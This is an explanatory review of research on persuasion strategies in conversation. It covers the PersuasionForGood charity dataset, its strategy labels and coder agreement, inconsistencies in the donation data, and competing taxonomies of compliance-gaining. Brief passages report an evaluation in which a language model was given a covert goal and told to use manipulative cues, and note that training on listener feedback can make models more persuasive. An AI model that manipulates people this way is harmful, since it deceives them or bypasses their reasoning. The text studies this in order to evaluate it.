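# Persuasion strategies in dialogue: how they are labelled, whether they work, and whether language models can learn them

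## What is a persuasion strategy?

A persuasion strategy is a recognisable way of trying to change what someone thinks or does through conversation, such as appealing to their emotions or offering to match their donation. Psychologists have studied these strategies for decades. Computer scientists now build programs that identify them in text and conversational systems that use them.

In a typed conversation about the charity Save the Children, one participant asks, "Are you connected with the NGO yourself?" The other answers, "No, but i want to donate some amount from this survey." The second speaker answers the question and, by saying they want to donate, also sets an example for the first to follow. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) call this persuasion strategy self-modeling in *Persuasion for Good*. They collected 1,017 such conversations in a dataset called PersuasionForGood.

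The persuader is the one making the case, and the persuadee is the one they are trying to persuade. A machine can play either role. The outcome is whatever the persuader was trying to bring about. In this case it was a gift of money, and the persuadee could give away some or all of a small payment they received for taking part.

*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, reports a working definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. He defines persuasion as an intentional and successful attempt to influence someone's mental state by communicating, while that person stays free to choose. The freedom condition rules out force. Requiring success is awkward for studying strategies, because annotators (the people who assign the labels) mark a sentence as self-modeling whether or not anybody gives. If only successes counted as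 persuasion, researchers could not ask which strategies fail. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes persuasion more loosely, as influence through communication, whether by argument, emotion or authority. This definition suits the study of strategies better because it does not require success.

### What a label picks out

Messages with the same subject and goal can use different persuasion strategies. Bozdag and colleagues reproduce three messages against smoking as examples. The first, a logical appeal, lists lung cancer and heart disease and asks for a logical choice. The second, a negative emotional appeal, dwells on the pain that the smoker's relatives will feel. The third uses false information, claiming that a single puff can cause instant, irreversible brain damage. In practice, strategy and subject are not always separate. One of the ten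 strategies in *Persuasion for Good* is "donation information", meaning details of how to give and where the money goes, and Bozdag and colleagues point out that this label is specific to one task.

Conversations also contain sentences that serve no strategy, such as greetings and thanks. Wang and colleagues put 1,737 of the persuaders' 4,313 labelled sentences, about 40%, in this leftover class, which even includes requests for a donation. Every persuader has to ask at some point, so asking cannot explain why some conversations succeed and others fail. Requests are also so frequent that they might have diluted the results for everything else. Leaving them out of the strategies is sensible when all the conversations share one task, but it would be a poor choice for street fundraising, for example, where some people may never ask.

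The question "Do you have kids?" counts as a strategy in this scheme, a "personal-related inquiry", though it would pass for small talk almost anywhere else. The reasoning is that the answer helps the persuader find a fitting appeal, and that showing interest improves relations between the two speakers. Whether a sentence counts as a strategy therefore depends on what it does in the conversation, which an annotator has to judge.

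A label also doesn't record how the move affected the listener. An annotator can label a persuader's sentence about violence in Syria an "emotion appeal", meaning an attempt to stir feeling, but cannot tell from the sentence whether the persuadee felt anything. Finding out whether a strategy works requires a separate measurement, preferably with a comparison group that was not exposed to the strategy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, separately measured how often an AI system used manipulative cues and how much people changed their beliefs and choices. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict whether people changed.

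### Attitudes and behaviour

Persuasion can have two kinds of outcome, a change in attitude or a change in behaviour. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a general evaluation that a person holds of themselves, other people, objects or issues. Behaviour is what the person goes on to do, such as signing a petition or giving money. Researchers usually measure attitudes by asking people about them. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They then tested behaviour with two further tasks, one asking participants to commit in principle and the other asking them to commit money.

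The gap between what people say and what they do can be wide. In the labelled part of PersuasionForGood, 236 persuadees agreed to donate. When they entered an amount in private, 88 (37%) gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had promised, and seven gave more. (The paper reports 43% for the first group, which doesn't match its own counts.) A study that measured only promises would have counted all 236 as successes. In the early 1970s, similar doubts led some psychologists to suggest abandoning the concept of attitude, because it seemed to predict behaviour so badly. By the end of that decade, researchers had worked out conditions under which attitudes do predict behaviour, and the concept survived.

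### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Researchers disagree about how it relates to persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a harmful subset of persuasion, whereas *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the two as overlapping. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) discusses a third view, which places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. He finds this too crude, because dressing up for a job interview is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

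The dispute affects how one reads a list of strategies, because a strategy label alone does not settle whether a sentence is manipulative. Wang and colleagues count guilt among the feelings that an emotion appeal may stir, alongside empathy and anger, so one label covers both a moving story and a guilt trip. Many people would call the guilt trip manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses this case to object to a popular definition of manipulation as hidden influence, since the target of a guilt trip can hardly fail to notice it. The same entry allows that making someone feel guilty may be fair if what they intend to do is seriously immoral. Bengio and colleagues, who define manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, concede that the boundary is contentious in practice.

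### Two routes to a changed mind

Petty and Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in response to conflicting experimental results. By the 1970s psychologists had run a vast number of persuasion experiments, and nearly every factor they had tested increased persuasion in some situations, had no effect in others and reduced it in others. Even expert speakers were sometimes less persuasive than inexpert ones.

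Petty and Cacioppo's explanation depends on elaboration, which is how carefully a person thinks about the arguments on an issue. In what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, the person weighs the arguments against what they already know and judges the issue on its merits. In the peripheral route, the person hardly considers the arguments and relies on a simple cue, such as a likeable speaker or an expert's opinion. These routes are the ends of a continuum, and most cases lie somewhere between. A donor who reads a charity's accounts is close to the central end, while one who gives because the person asking seems nice is close to the peripheral end.

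Two things decide how far along it a person gets:

- **Motivation.** People think harder about a message when it affects them personally or when they feel responsible for the decision. Some also simply enjoy thinking more than others do, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.
- **Ability.** Distraction, an obscure message or a lack of background knowledge can all prevent careful thought, even in someone who wants to get the answer right.

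Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and tests each option against what she knows. The other doesn't care or doesn't know the material, and picks answers by rules of thumb, such as that "a" is seldom correct. The second student may still be thinking quite hard, but he is on the peripheral route because none of his thinking is about the subject of the question.

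An early test of the model on advertising only partly supported it. Petty and Cacioppo showed people a shampoo advertisement and varied the strength of its arguments, the looks of its endorsers and whether the product would be on sale locally. As expected, strong arguments mattered more when the shampoo was going to be available. But the endorsers' looks mattered equally in both conditions, when they should have mattered less to people who could soon buy the shampoo and so had a reason to think about it. The researchers suspected that viewers had taken the endorsers' hair as evidence about the shampoo.

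For the next attempt, *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann chose disposable razors, after checking that most people considered a celebrity's endorsement irrelevant to a razor's quality. They randomly assigned 160 students to eight groups of 20. Half the students learned that the advertised razor would soon be on sale nearby and that they could choose a razor to take home. The others expected to choose a different kind of product. Within each half, the advertisement carried strong or weak arguments and featured sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Argument quality made more difference to the students who were going to choose a razor, and the celebrities made more difference to the others.

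Still, the shampoo result suggests that the same feature can be a cue to one person and an argument to another, so we can't tell from a strategy label which route a listener took. A careful donor may treat a charity's good rating as solid evidence, while a distracted one may simply find it reassuring. The result also exposes a weakness in the model. Unless researchers establish beforehand how people will treat a feature, they can explain almost any result afterwards by reclassifying the feature as a cue or an argument.

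Petty and Cacioppo hold that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, stand up better to counter-arguments and predict behaviour better than those formed by the peripheral route. Persuasion by either route can be honest or manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* notes that emotional framing can work through cues unrelated to the merits, but so does a reputable charity's good name when someone trusts it without checking its accounts, and that is not manipulation. A fabricated statistic, meanwhile, may deceive someone who thinks it through, which is the central route.

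### Personality and moral values

If people differ in what they attend to and care about, the best strategy may differ from one persuadee to the next. To test this, Wang and colleagues had participants fill in psychological questionnaires before they talked.

The Big Five personality traits are openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (the tendency to worry and become upset). Wang and colleagues measured them with 25 questions. Each person receives a score on every trait rather than being assigned a single personality type.

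Moral foundations are the broad concerns that people draw on when they judge right and wrong. Wang and colleagues used 23 questions to measure how much weight each participant gave to six of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and freedom. Someone who scores high on care is very concerned about suffering, so one might expect them to respond to an appeal on behalf of children.

### Language models, prompting and training

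A language model is a computer program that has learned from examples how to produce text. Its weights are numbers that determine what it writes in response to a given input. During training, an algorithm goes through the examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Developers first train the model on an enormous and varied body of text, much of it from the internet, then refine it on narrower material or with feedback on its answers.

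Prompting a model to persuade means putting instructions in its prompt, for instance to tell a personal story and then ask for a small gift. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it goes back to its usual behaviour without the instructions. Akbulut and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini 3 Pro this way, giving it a covert goal in two conditions. In one, they told it to use particular manipulative cues. In the other, they did not ask for such cues and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

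Training for persuasion changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example conversations so that it imitates them. They can also use feedback about whether listeners were convinced, which Bengio and colleagues report can make a model more persuasive. Anyone with access to a chatbot can write a prompt, but training requires data, computing power and a way to change the weights. Training can also give a model habits that nobody has named, whereas a prompt has to put the desired strategy into words.

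That last possibility complicates what would otherwise be a simple sequence of questions. The first is whether people can agree on which strategy a sentence uses, and whether a program can learn to do the same. If not, a link between a strategy and donations means very little. The next questions are whether the strategies help to explain who gives, whether a machine can choose among them and use them on real people, and what happens when it does. Bozdag and colleagues divide the field along similar lines, into evaluating persuasion, generating it and safeguarding against it, and they find the safeguards the least explored. The effects of machine persuasion matter even if the strategies don't explain who gives, because a language model might become very persuasive without using any listed strategy.

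## How was the main dataset of persuasive conversations made?

Wang and colleagues recruited the speakers for PersuasionForGood on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Over two months, 1,285 participants held 1,017 two-person conversations, so some must have taken part more than once. The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity because it is one of the best known in the world. They later labelled the persuasion strategies in 300 of the conversations.

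### From survey to donation

Participants first answered a survey of 62 questions. It included the Big Five and moral foundations questionnaires, ten questions about broad values, such as tradition and benevolence, and four about whether the person tends to decide by reasoning or by intuition. The answers gave each participant 23 scores: five for personality, six for moral foundations, ten for values and two for decision style.

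Wang and colleagues then assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee at random, so that the persuader's strategies would be unrelated to the persuadee's character. Random assignment guarantees this only at the start of the conversation, because a persuader can change approach when the other person seems reluctant. The persuaders saw tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences, while the persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity.

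Each participant had to take at least ten turns. The average was 10.43, so most pairs stopped at or near the minimum, and some struggled to fill ten turns. Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, hosts a copy of the data with several sample conversations. In one, the pair discuss the warm weather and an approaching tropical storm for seven turns each before the persuader mentions the charity. In another, a pair agree on a donation of one penny and then chat about the rain.

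After the conversation, both people typed into a text box how much of their payment they wanted to give. The entry was private, so either could break a promise without the other finding out. Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) gave something, as did 424 (42%) of the persuaders. A second survey then asked participants about their age, their income and how engaged they had felt in the conversation.

### Ten strategies

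Wang and colleagues based their labels on theories of persuasion and on ten randomly chosen conversations. They labelled sentences rather than whole turns because about half the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings. For example, a persuader might promise to donate and then explain in the same turn how the money reaches the charity. A single label would miss one of these. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used language models to annotate the whole dataset but gave each turn only one label, which they acknowledge may undercount strategies that occur together.

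Seven of the ten strategies are appeals, which try to change the persuadee's attitude or decision directly. The other three are inquiries, which are questions that prepare for an appeal. The counts below come from the 300 labelled conversations.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites credentials or facts about the charity to earn trust | "the charity is highly rated" | 779 |
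| Donation information | Explains how to give and where the money goes | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." | 362 |
| Logical appeal | Uses reasoning and evidence, for instance about what a gift would achieve | "Your donation could possible go to this problem and help many young children." | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tells a story or tries to stir empathy, anger or guilt | "This should make you mad and want to help." | 237 |
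| Self-modeling | Says they will donate, as an example to follow | "I will match your donation." | 150 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a little first, then for more | "sometimes even a small help is a lot" | 134 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or of receiving help | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." | 91 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for opinions or expectations about the task | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 |
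| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about relevant personal experience | "Have you donated to charity before?" | 151 |

Credibility appeals make up 30% of the sentences that use a persuasion strategy, while personal stories make up less than 4%. Any finding about personal stories therefore depends on far fewer examples.

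The examples don't always fit the definitions. Wang and colleagues' second example of a logical appeal, "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today", contains neither reasoning nor evidence. Foot-in-the-door is a sequence of two requests, but the label goes on a single sentence, so a remark that small gifts help can get the label even if no larger request follows. In the conversation about the penny, the persuadee said they had nothing to spare, and the persuader never asked for more than the penny.

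Some category boundaries also moved when Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reused the scheme in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* for a chatbot that asks for donations. Although five of the six researchers had worked on the original dataset, they list the question about having donated before as a non-personal inquiry, while the 2019 scheme treats it as personal.

### The labels in a conversation

Wang and colleagues print one labelled conversation in full. The persuader first asks whether the other person is interested in protecting children's rights, which the coders labelled a source-related inquiry. The persuader then introduces the charity and gives its web address, which are labelled credibility appeals. Two emotion appeals follow, one about Syrian children living with the daily threat of violence and one reporting that 1,000 children were killed or injured in two months.

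When the persuadee asks about a connection with the charity, the persuader says they have none but plan to donate (self-modeling), and explains that the research team will pass the money on (donation information). The persuader then asks directly for a donation, which doesn't count as a strategy, and the persuadee offers to match whatever the persuader gives. The persuader replies that if the persuadee gives the full $0.30, the persuader will have no moral right to give less (self-modeling). The persuader adds that small sums mean a lot in poor countries (foot-in-the-door) and proposes that both give everything, and the persuadee agrees.

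Several of these labels could reasonably have been different. The casualty figure is evidence, which is part of the definition of a logical appeal. In self-modeling, the persuader is supposed to set an example, but in the remark about moral right, the persuader promises to follow the persuadee's.

The order of events in this conversation is fairly typical. Across the labelled set, source-related inquiries mostly fall in the first three turns, and credibility appeals cluster near the beginning. Logical and emotion appeals are frequent in the middle, and donation information tends to come late, when some persuadees have already decided to give. Personal stories, self-modeling and foot-in-the-door are spread more evenly. The 2019 study recorded where human persuaders used each strategy, but it did not test whether another order would have raised more money. Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe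 the fixed order of their chatbot's appeals, which starts with credibility, as the optimal order recommended by that study.

### Agreement between the coders

Four research assistants did the labelling. They first labelled the same ten conversations independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme. They then practised in two rounds on five further conversations, until Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.70 for all categories.

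Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after allowing for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agree no more often than randomly shuffled labels would. In the finished dataset, two labels drawn at random would differ about 78% of the time, so if alpha for the whole scheme were exactly 0.70, two coders would disagree on about 23% of sentences (0.30 × 0.78).

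The correction for chance matters most for rare labels. Only about 2% of the sentences are personal stories. If two coders each marked 2% of the sentences as personal stories but never marked the same one, they would still agree on about 96% of all sentences, and alpha would be slightly below zero. An alpha of 0.70 for this label means that when one coder marks a sentence as a personal story, the other does too about 71% of the time.

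That is decent agreement for a task with so many judgement calls, but the evidence for it is limited. The labelled conversations contain about 14 persuader sentences each, so five of them would give about 70 sentences, with perhaps one or two personal stories among them. Changing one label could greatly shift the alpha for personal stories. The coders labelled the remaining conversations separately, and Wang and colleagues give no agreement figure for those.

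### Promises and gifts

In the labelled conversations, 88 of the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate gave nothing. Wang and colleagues' percentages for broken and exceeded promises don't match a total of 236 people, but they would all fit a total between 203 and 207. The researchers may have divided by a smaller group, perhaps one without repeat participants.

Broken promises are harder to count in the full dataset because nobody labelled the persuadees' intentions by hand. In *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent*, Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues (2022) used a text pattern to find persuadees who promised a sum of money and then gave none. A Hugging Face page that apparently describes one of the same team's programs gives the number as 146, or 14% of all conversations, compared with 29% in the hand-labelled set. The true number is probably a good deal higher, because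 the pattern matches only sums written in figures and misses anyone who simply says they would be happy to donate.

Later researchers have also counted donors differently. *Keeping Up Appearances* (2020), a study of how speakers protect or threaten each other's self-image, has 231 donor conversations and 65 non-donor conversations. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, report donations in 220 of the 300 labelled conversations. But if 88 of the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate gave nothing, at most 212 can have donated, even if everyone else did. Both studies probably counted promises. Counting promises makes a large difference, since 79% of persuadees in the labelled set promised to give, while 54% in the full dataset actually gave.

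### Two different averages

Wang and colleagues report an average donation of $0.35, whereas Petrova and colleagues report $2.17 for the same 1,017 conversations. Both count 545 donors, so the difference must lie in the amounts. The higher average can't be right if everyone followed the rules, because Sanders and colleagues give the permitted range as $0 to $2. (The limit may have been lower for some participants, as both speakers in the printed conversation treat $0.30 as the full payment.)

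Many donations recorded in the released data are outside the permitted range. Sanders and colleagues discarded the conversations with these donations, as well as those with broken promises, and had 751 left. If 146 of the discarded conversations had broken promises, the other 120 had donations outside the range. Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome*, removed only donations above $20 and kept 997 conversations, so 20 of the recorded donations were more than ten times the limit.

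These entries are enough to explain the gap between the two averages. An average of $2.17 implies a total of about $2,200. If 425 of the donors stayed within the limit, they gave at most $850, so at least $1,350 must have come from the impossible entries. The lower average implies a total of about $360. Wang and colleagues probably removed or corrected the impossible amounts, while Petrova and colleagues kept them. It is unclear why people entered such amounts, though some may have typed 50 to mean fifty cents.

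Goodall and colleagues report an even stranger average of $39.74 for the labelled conversations, with a median of $0.25. That average implies a total of about $11,900, more than five times the total that Petrova and colleagues' average implies for the whole dataset. A few enormous figures must have raised the average, and they are probably amounts that people promised rather than gave.

Anyone studying how much people give therefore has to clean the amounts first. Whether a persuadee donated is a more reliable measure, because someone who enters an impossible sum has still chosen to donate.

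### Limits of the design

The persuaders were strangers working for pay, who didn't need to know or care about the charity. In one of the sample conversations on Hugging Face, the persuader starts describing a different organisation, which helps children in West Africa. The persuadee points out the mistake, asks several questions about Save the Children and ends up telling the persuader which companies support it. The persuadee still promises to donate, but it is hard to credit any of the persuader's strategies for that.

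The tips make it harder to learn from the dataset how people persuade without guidance. Persuaders who have just read example sentences will probably use some of them, so the label counts partly reflect the researchers' advice. The tips may also have made the conversations easier to label, since people who follow written examples are likely to produce clearer cases of each strategy than people who improvise.

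The persuadees had little at stake. They were giving away money they had only just earned, and a penny counted as a donation just as $2 did. A strategy that persuades a stranger to give a penny may not persuade them to give $50 from their household budget. The charity's fame also matters, because many persuadees would already have heard of Save the Children and had some opinion of it. Persuaders for an unknown charity would have to establish that it was genuine, so credibility appeals might matter more.

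The study also had no comparison group of people who could donate without first talking to a persuader. Some of the 545 donors would presumably have given to a well-known children's charity without the conversation, but we can't estimate how many from the dataset.

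## Why do lists of strategies differ so much?

Researchers can read the same conversations and disagree about what counts as a strategy. In the ten-label scheme for PersuasionForGood, asking whether someone has heard of the charity is a strategy, but asking them for money is not. Petrova and colleagues relabelled the same conversations with a list of 41 strategies and did nearly the opposite. They put questions about the charity under "conversation management", along with greetings, and made "call to action" a strategy, which was their fourth most frequent, with 635 turns.

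### From 16 strategies to 820, and down to 64

Marwell and Schmitt (1967), in *Compliance-Gaining Behavior*, set out to write a "preliminary list" of the ways people get others to do what they want. The list they published that year has 16 strategies, many of them in pairs. A persuader can promise a reward or threaten a punishment. They can say that good things will naturally follow if the listener complies, or bad things if the listener refuses (positive and negative "expertise"). They can also say that people the listener values will think better of the listener for complying, or worse for refusing (positive and negative "esteem"). Other strategies include calling in a debt, giving something before asking, and punishing someone until they give in. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) note in *Social Influence across conversational contexts* that Marwell and Schmitt started from an existing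 theory of the sources of social power, which include reward and coercion.

Boster (1977) reprints the list in the dissertation *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection* and objects that its categories overlap. For example, a father might tell his son, "Your friends would be proud of you if you did well in math." This counts as positive esteem because it is about what other people will think, and as positive expertise because it describes a good consequence of complying. In the list's favour, Boster reports that researchers in three later studies were able to write a message for every strategy in each of 11 new situations. So a list can be useful for inventing messages even if it is poor for sorting them.

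Marwell and Schmitt also tried to group their strategies by experiment. They gave 608 undergraduates four imaginary situations with 16 messages each, and asked which messages they would use. A factor analysis, which finds items that the same people tend to accept or reject together, produced five groups. Boster argues that this was the wrong kind of evidence. A student who is willing to threaten may also be willing to call in a debt, but that doesn't make calling in a debt a kind of threat. Whether one strategy belongs under another, such as "promise" under the broader "rewarding activity", depends on how researchers define them. Petrova and colleagues list these two as separate strategies, and their model used "rewarding activity" 71 times and never used "promise".

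The psychologist Robert Cialdini instead studied the techniques that marketers, fundraisers and salespeople teach and use, often by taking part himself. He reasoned that competition weeds out methods that fail, so the methods still taught should point to the principles behind successful persuasion. In a 1984 book he named six principles: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity.

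Cialdini's argument is plausible, but a trade can keep a useless habit for decades if it does no harm, and methods that survive in selling may not suit a conversation between friends. His six principles also differ in kind from Marwell and Schmitt's 16 strategies. A principle is meant to explain why a move works, so one principle can cover several moves. Reciprocity, for example, covers both giving something in advance and calling in a debt. Threats, however, have no obvious place among the six principles.

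By the 1990s the literature was full of such lists. In 1994 Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole published a critique subtitled "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion". According to Changing Minds' *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies*, an online summary, they found more than 820 strategies in academic work and reduced them to 64. That is about 13 published strategies for each one they kept, which suggests that much of the variety was in the names. But other researchers might have ended up with 40 or 90, because merging two strategies means judging that they are the same, and Boster's example of the proud friends shows how uncertain that judgement can be.

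### Theory, data and language models

A researcher who starts from theory can include strategies that don't appear in the conversations being studied, but the list also ends up with unnecessary labels. Petrova and colleagues began with 45 candidates, drawn mainly from Cialdini and from Marwell and Schmitt, and merged those that proved hard to tell apart in a trial. Their main model never used five of the remaining 41, including "confusion induction" and "punishing activity". Some similar labels also stayed separate, such as "moral appeal" and "appeal to values", or "rational appeal" and "logical appeal".

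Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, also start from theory, but their list is much shorter. They combine the elaboration likelihood model with motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. Their nine techniques, such as "reflection of feelings" and "giving examples", fall into three groups. Socio-emotional strategies build rapport, cognitive ones use arguments and examples, and interactive ones keep the conversation going and lower resistance.

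Researchers can instead build a list by reading what people say and naming the strategies they find. *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) argued that lists built this way are more valid and more reliable. They fit the material they came from well, but may not fit other material. When Muir and colleagues tried their list on several kinds of transcripts, they found pressure only in a conversation in which an adult was grooming a child online. A list built only from charity conversations might therefore have no label for pressure.

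Muir and colleagues wanted a list that would suit any one-to-one conversation. They screened 2,129 records, took strategies from 34 theoretical and empirical articles, and kept techniques that occurred in more than one setting. This gave them 42 techniques under seven strategies. Two members of the team then labelled 12 transcripts with the seven strategies and agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97. This may overstate their agreement, because an intraclass correlation compares quantities. If the researchers compared how often each rater used a label, the raters could have matched while choosing different sentences. They also didn't test agreement on the 42 techniques, which are much harder to tell apart.

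Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, had a language model do much of the work. They studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge, called a delta, to anyone who changes it. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model read each reply and named its strategies in one or two words, which produced more than 1,700 different phrases.
2. The model grouped the phrases into broad categories, with further rounds for any that it had left out.
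3. The researchers combined and reorganised the categories and dropped those with fewer than ten instances. The model then wrote descriptions of the ten that remained.
4. The model went through the replies again and marked each of the ten categories as present or absent.

The model produced about twice as many strategy names from one forum as Kellermann and Cole had found in the academic literature. Grouping the names into categories did not remove the overlaps. Citing evidence is in "establishing credibility and authority", while data and statistics are in "using logical reasoning and evidence". Reframing an issue is in "providing alternative perspectives" and also has its own category. One category also combines personal attacks with emotional language, although an insult has little in common with a moving story.

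Freeborn and colleagues also tested a list drawn from research on social influence, and found that the model-made list predicted deltas slightly better. This is weak evidence that models make better lists in general, because the model-made list came from the same forum as the replies it was used to predict. The method also still relies on theory. The model was presumably trained on a great deal of writing about persuasion, so "appealing to logic" may come from textbooks rather than from a pattern in the Reddit data.

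Lists also differ in how much text gets a label. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) labels both sentences and spans, which are stretches of text of any length. It contains about 7,500 labelled spans in 222 documents, or 34 per document. The table compares six schemes that researchers now use.

| Scheme | Material | Unit labelled | Labels | Basis |
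|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Charity conversations | Sentence | 10 | Theory and ten sample conversations |
| Petrova and colleagues | The same conversations | Persuader's turn | 41 in 11 categories | Earlier lists, revised after a trial |
| Ma and colleagues | Conversations on varied topics | Turn | 9 in 3 groups | Elaboration likelihood model and motivational interviewing |
| Muir and colleagues | Several kinds of one-to-one conversation | Utterance | 42 in 7 strategies | Review of theory and data |
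| Piskorski and colleagues | Parliamentary debates and social media | Text span and sentence | 25 in 6 categories | Taxonomy of rhetorical techniques |
| Freeborn and colleagues | Replies on Change My View | Whole reply | 10 | A model's phrases, grouped by the model and edited by the researchers |

### One turn under three schemes

Petrova and colleagues quote a persuader who says, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The persuadee went on to donate.

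Under the 2019 scheme, an annotator would treat "That's great!" as no strategy. The rest is a single sentence that contains two moves. "Every bit helps" resembles the scheme's example of foot-in-the-door, and "I will match your donation" is its example of self-modeling. An annotator who chose self-modeling would record that the persuader sets an example, but not that the persuader encourages a small donation or that the persuader's gift depends on the persuadee's.

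Petrova and colleagues give the whole turn one label, reciprocity, which covers the bargain but not the praise or the remark about small gifts.

Ma and colleagues have no label for a matched donation. The closest is probably "affirmation and reassurance", because the persuader praises the persuadee's decision, but that label covers the friendly tone and not the money.

All of these labels are valid, but different labels can cover many of the same sentences. If one study reported that self-modeling raises donations and another reported that reciprocity does, a reader who treated these as separate findings might overestimate the evidence.

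### Why the categories overlap

Many labels overlap because a single list mixes several kinds of label. "Donation information" describes what a sentence is about. "Emotion appeal" describes the reaction the persuader hopes for, and Ma and colleagues likewise define their cognitive group by its influence on reasoning. "Foot-in-the-door" describes a place in a series of requests. Any sentence has a subject, an intended effect and a position in the conversation, so all three labels can be correct at once.

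Foot-in-the-door is hard to label because it takes two requests. Petrova and colleagues also include door-in-the-face, which has the same problem: the persuader opens with a request so large that the other person will refuse, then asks for less. The models they used were given the current turn and up to five earlier ones. When a persuader asked for a penny, that input didn't show whether a request for a dollar would follow. When the request for a dollar came, the request for a penny might have been more than five turns earlier.

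Wang and colleagues' annotators marked 134 sentences as foot-in-the-door in 300 conversations, while Petrova and colleagues' main model marked 45 turns in 1,017 conversations, about a tenth as many per conversation. Part of the gap arises because the model could give each turn only one label. But credibility appeals, which were subject to the same limit, became only four times rarer, so the rest of the gap probably reflects looser labelling in 2019, when a remark that small gifts help was enough to count as foot-in-the-door.

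One remedy is to let labels overlap, as Freeborn and colleagues do by marking each category as present or absent. Another is to record subject, intended effect and position separately. Either would capture more of the matched-donation turn, but both mean more work for annotators. Marking each of the 42 Bath techniques as present or absent would require 42 decisions about every utterance.

### How harmful and how hidden techniques seem

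Some researchers sort techniques by how acceptable they are. Muir and colleagues asked 164 people in the UK to imagine someone trying to talk them into something they were reluctant to do. The participants rated 40 of the 42 techniques on scales from 1 to 7, where a high score for covertness means that the persuader's intentions seemed hidden. The study left out the other two techniques, conceding an argument and withdrawing a claim, because people in a pilot study had not understood them.

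| Technique | Harm | Covertness |
|---|---|---|
| Being friendly and helpful | 2.11 | 5.06 |
| Using humour | 2.22 | 4.75 |
| Presenting logical reasons | 2.27 | 3.54 |
| Telling a story | 2.55 | 4.23 |
| Making an emotional plea | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| Eliciting guilt | 4.56 | 3.13 |
| Applying peer pressure | 4.60 | 2.66 |
| Making threats | 6.17 | 1.71 |

Raters judged friendliness the most hidden technique and threats the most obvious, although the researchers had predicted that manipulative and coercive techniques would seem the most covert. The result adds to the case against defining manipulation as hidden influence, since that definition would make humour more manipulative than a guilt trip.

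The scenario probably explains some of this result. It described a persuader who might want the participant's money, unpaid work or even help stealing from an employer, and such a person's friendliness is likely to hide a motive. That may not be true when the persuader has openly said that they are collecting for Save the Children.

Muir and colleagues also looked for natural groups in the ratings and found two, one for persuasion and one that combined manipulation and coercion. Of the 40 techniques, 18 fell mainly into the first group and 12 into the second. The other ten, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, did not fit clearly into either. People disagreed most about simply making a request, which some placed near persuasion and others near coercion. A designer who wanted a chatbot to avoid manipulative techniques could not get a definitive list from these results, though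 threats, intimidation and forcefulness would clearly be on it.

### Short lists or long ones?

One argument for a short list is that labellers agree more often when they use one. Petrova and colleagues had three language models label every turn with one of 41 strategies or nine conversation-management labels. All three models chose the same label on 34% of turns and the same broad category on 48%. Some of that increase is automatic, because merging two labels removes every disagreement between them. Merging also loses the information that the separate labels recorded.

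Short lists also give researchers more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real difference. Only 22 of the 41 strategies appear in at least 20 of the 1,017 conversations. About half of all persuadees donate, so for a strategy that appears in exactly 20 conversations, the difference in donation rates between those conversations and the others is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way. Each additional label tested also adds another chance of a false alarm. After the usual correction for 22 tests, the difference would have to reach about 34 points to count as significant. A category that appears in 72% of conversations, tested alongside ten others, would need a difference of only about 10 points.

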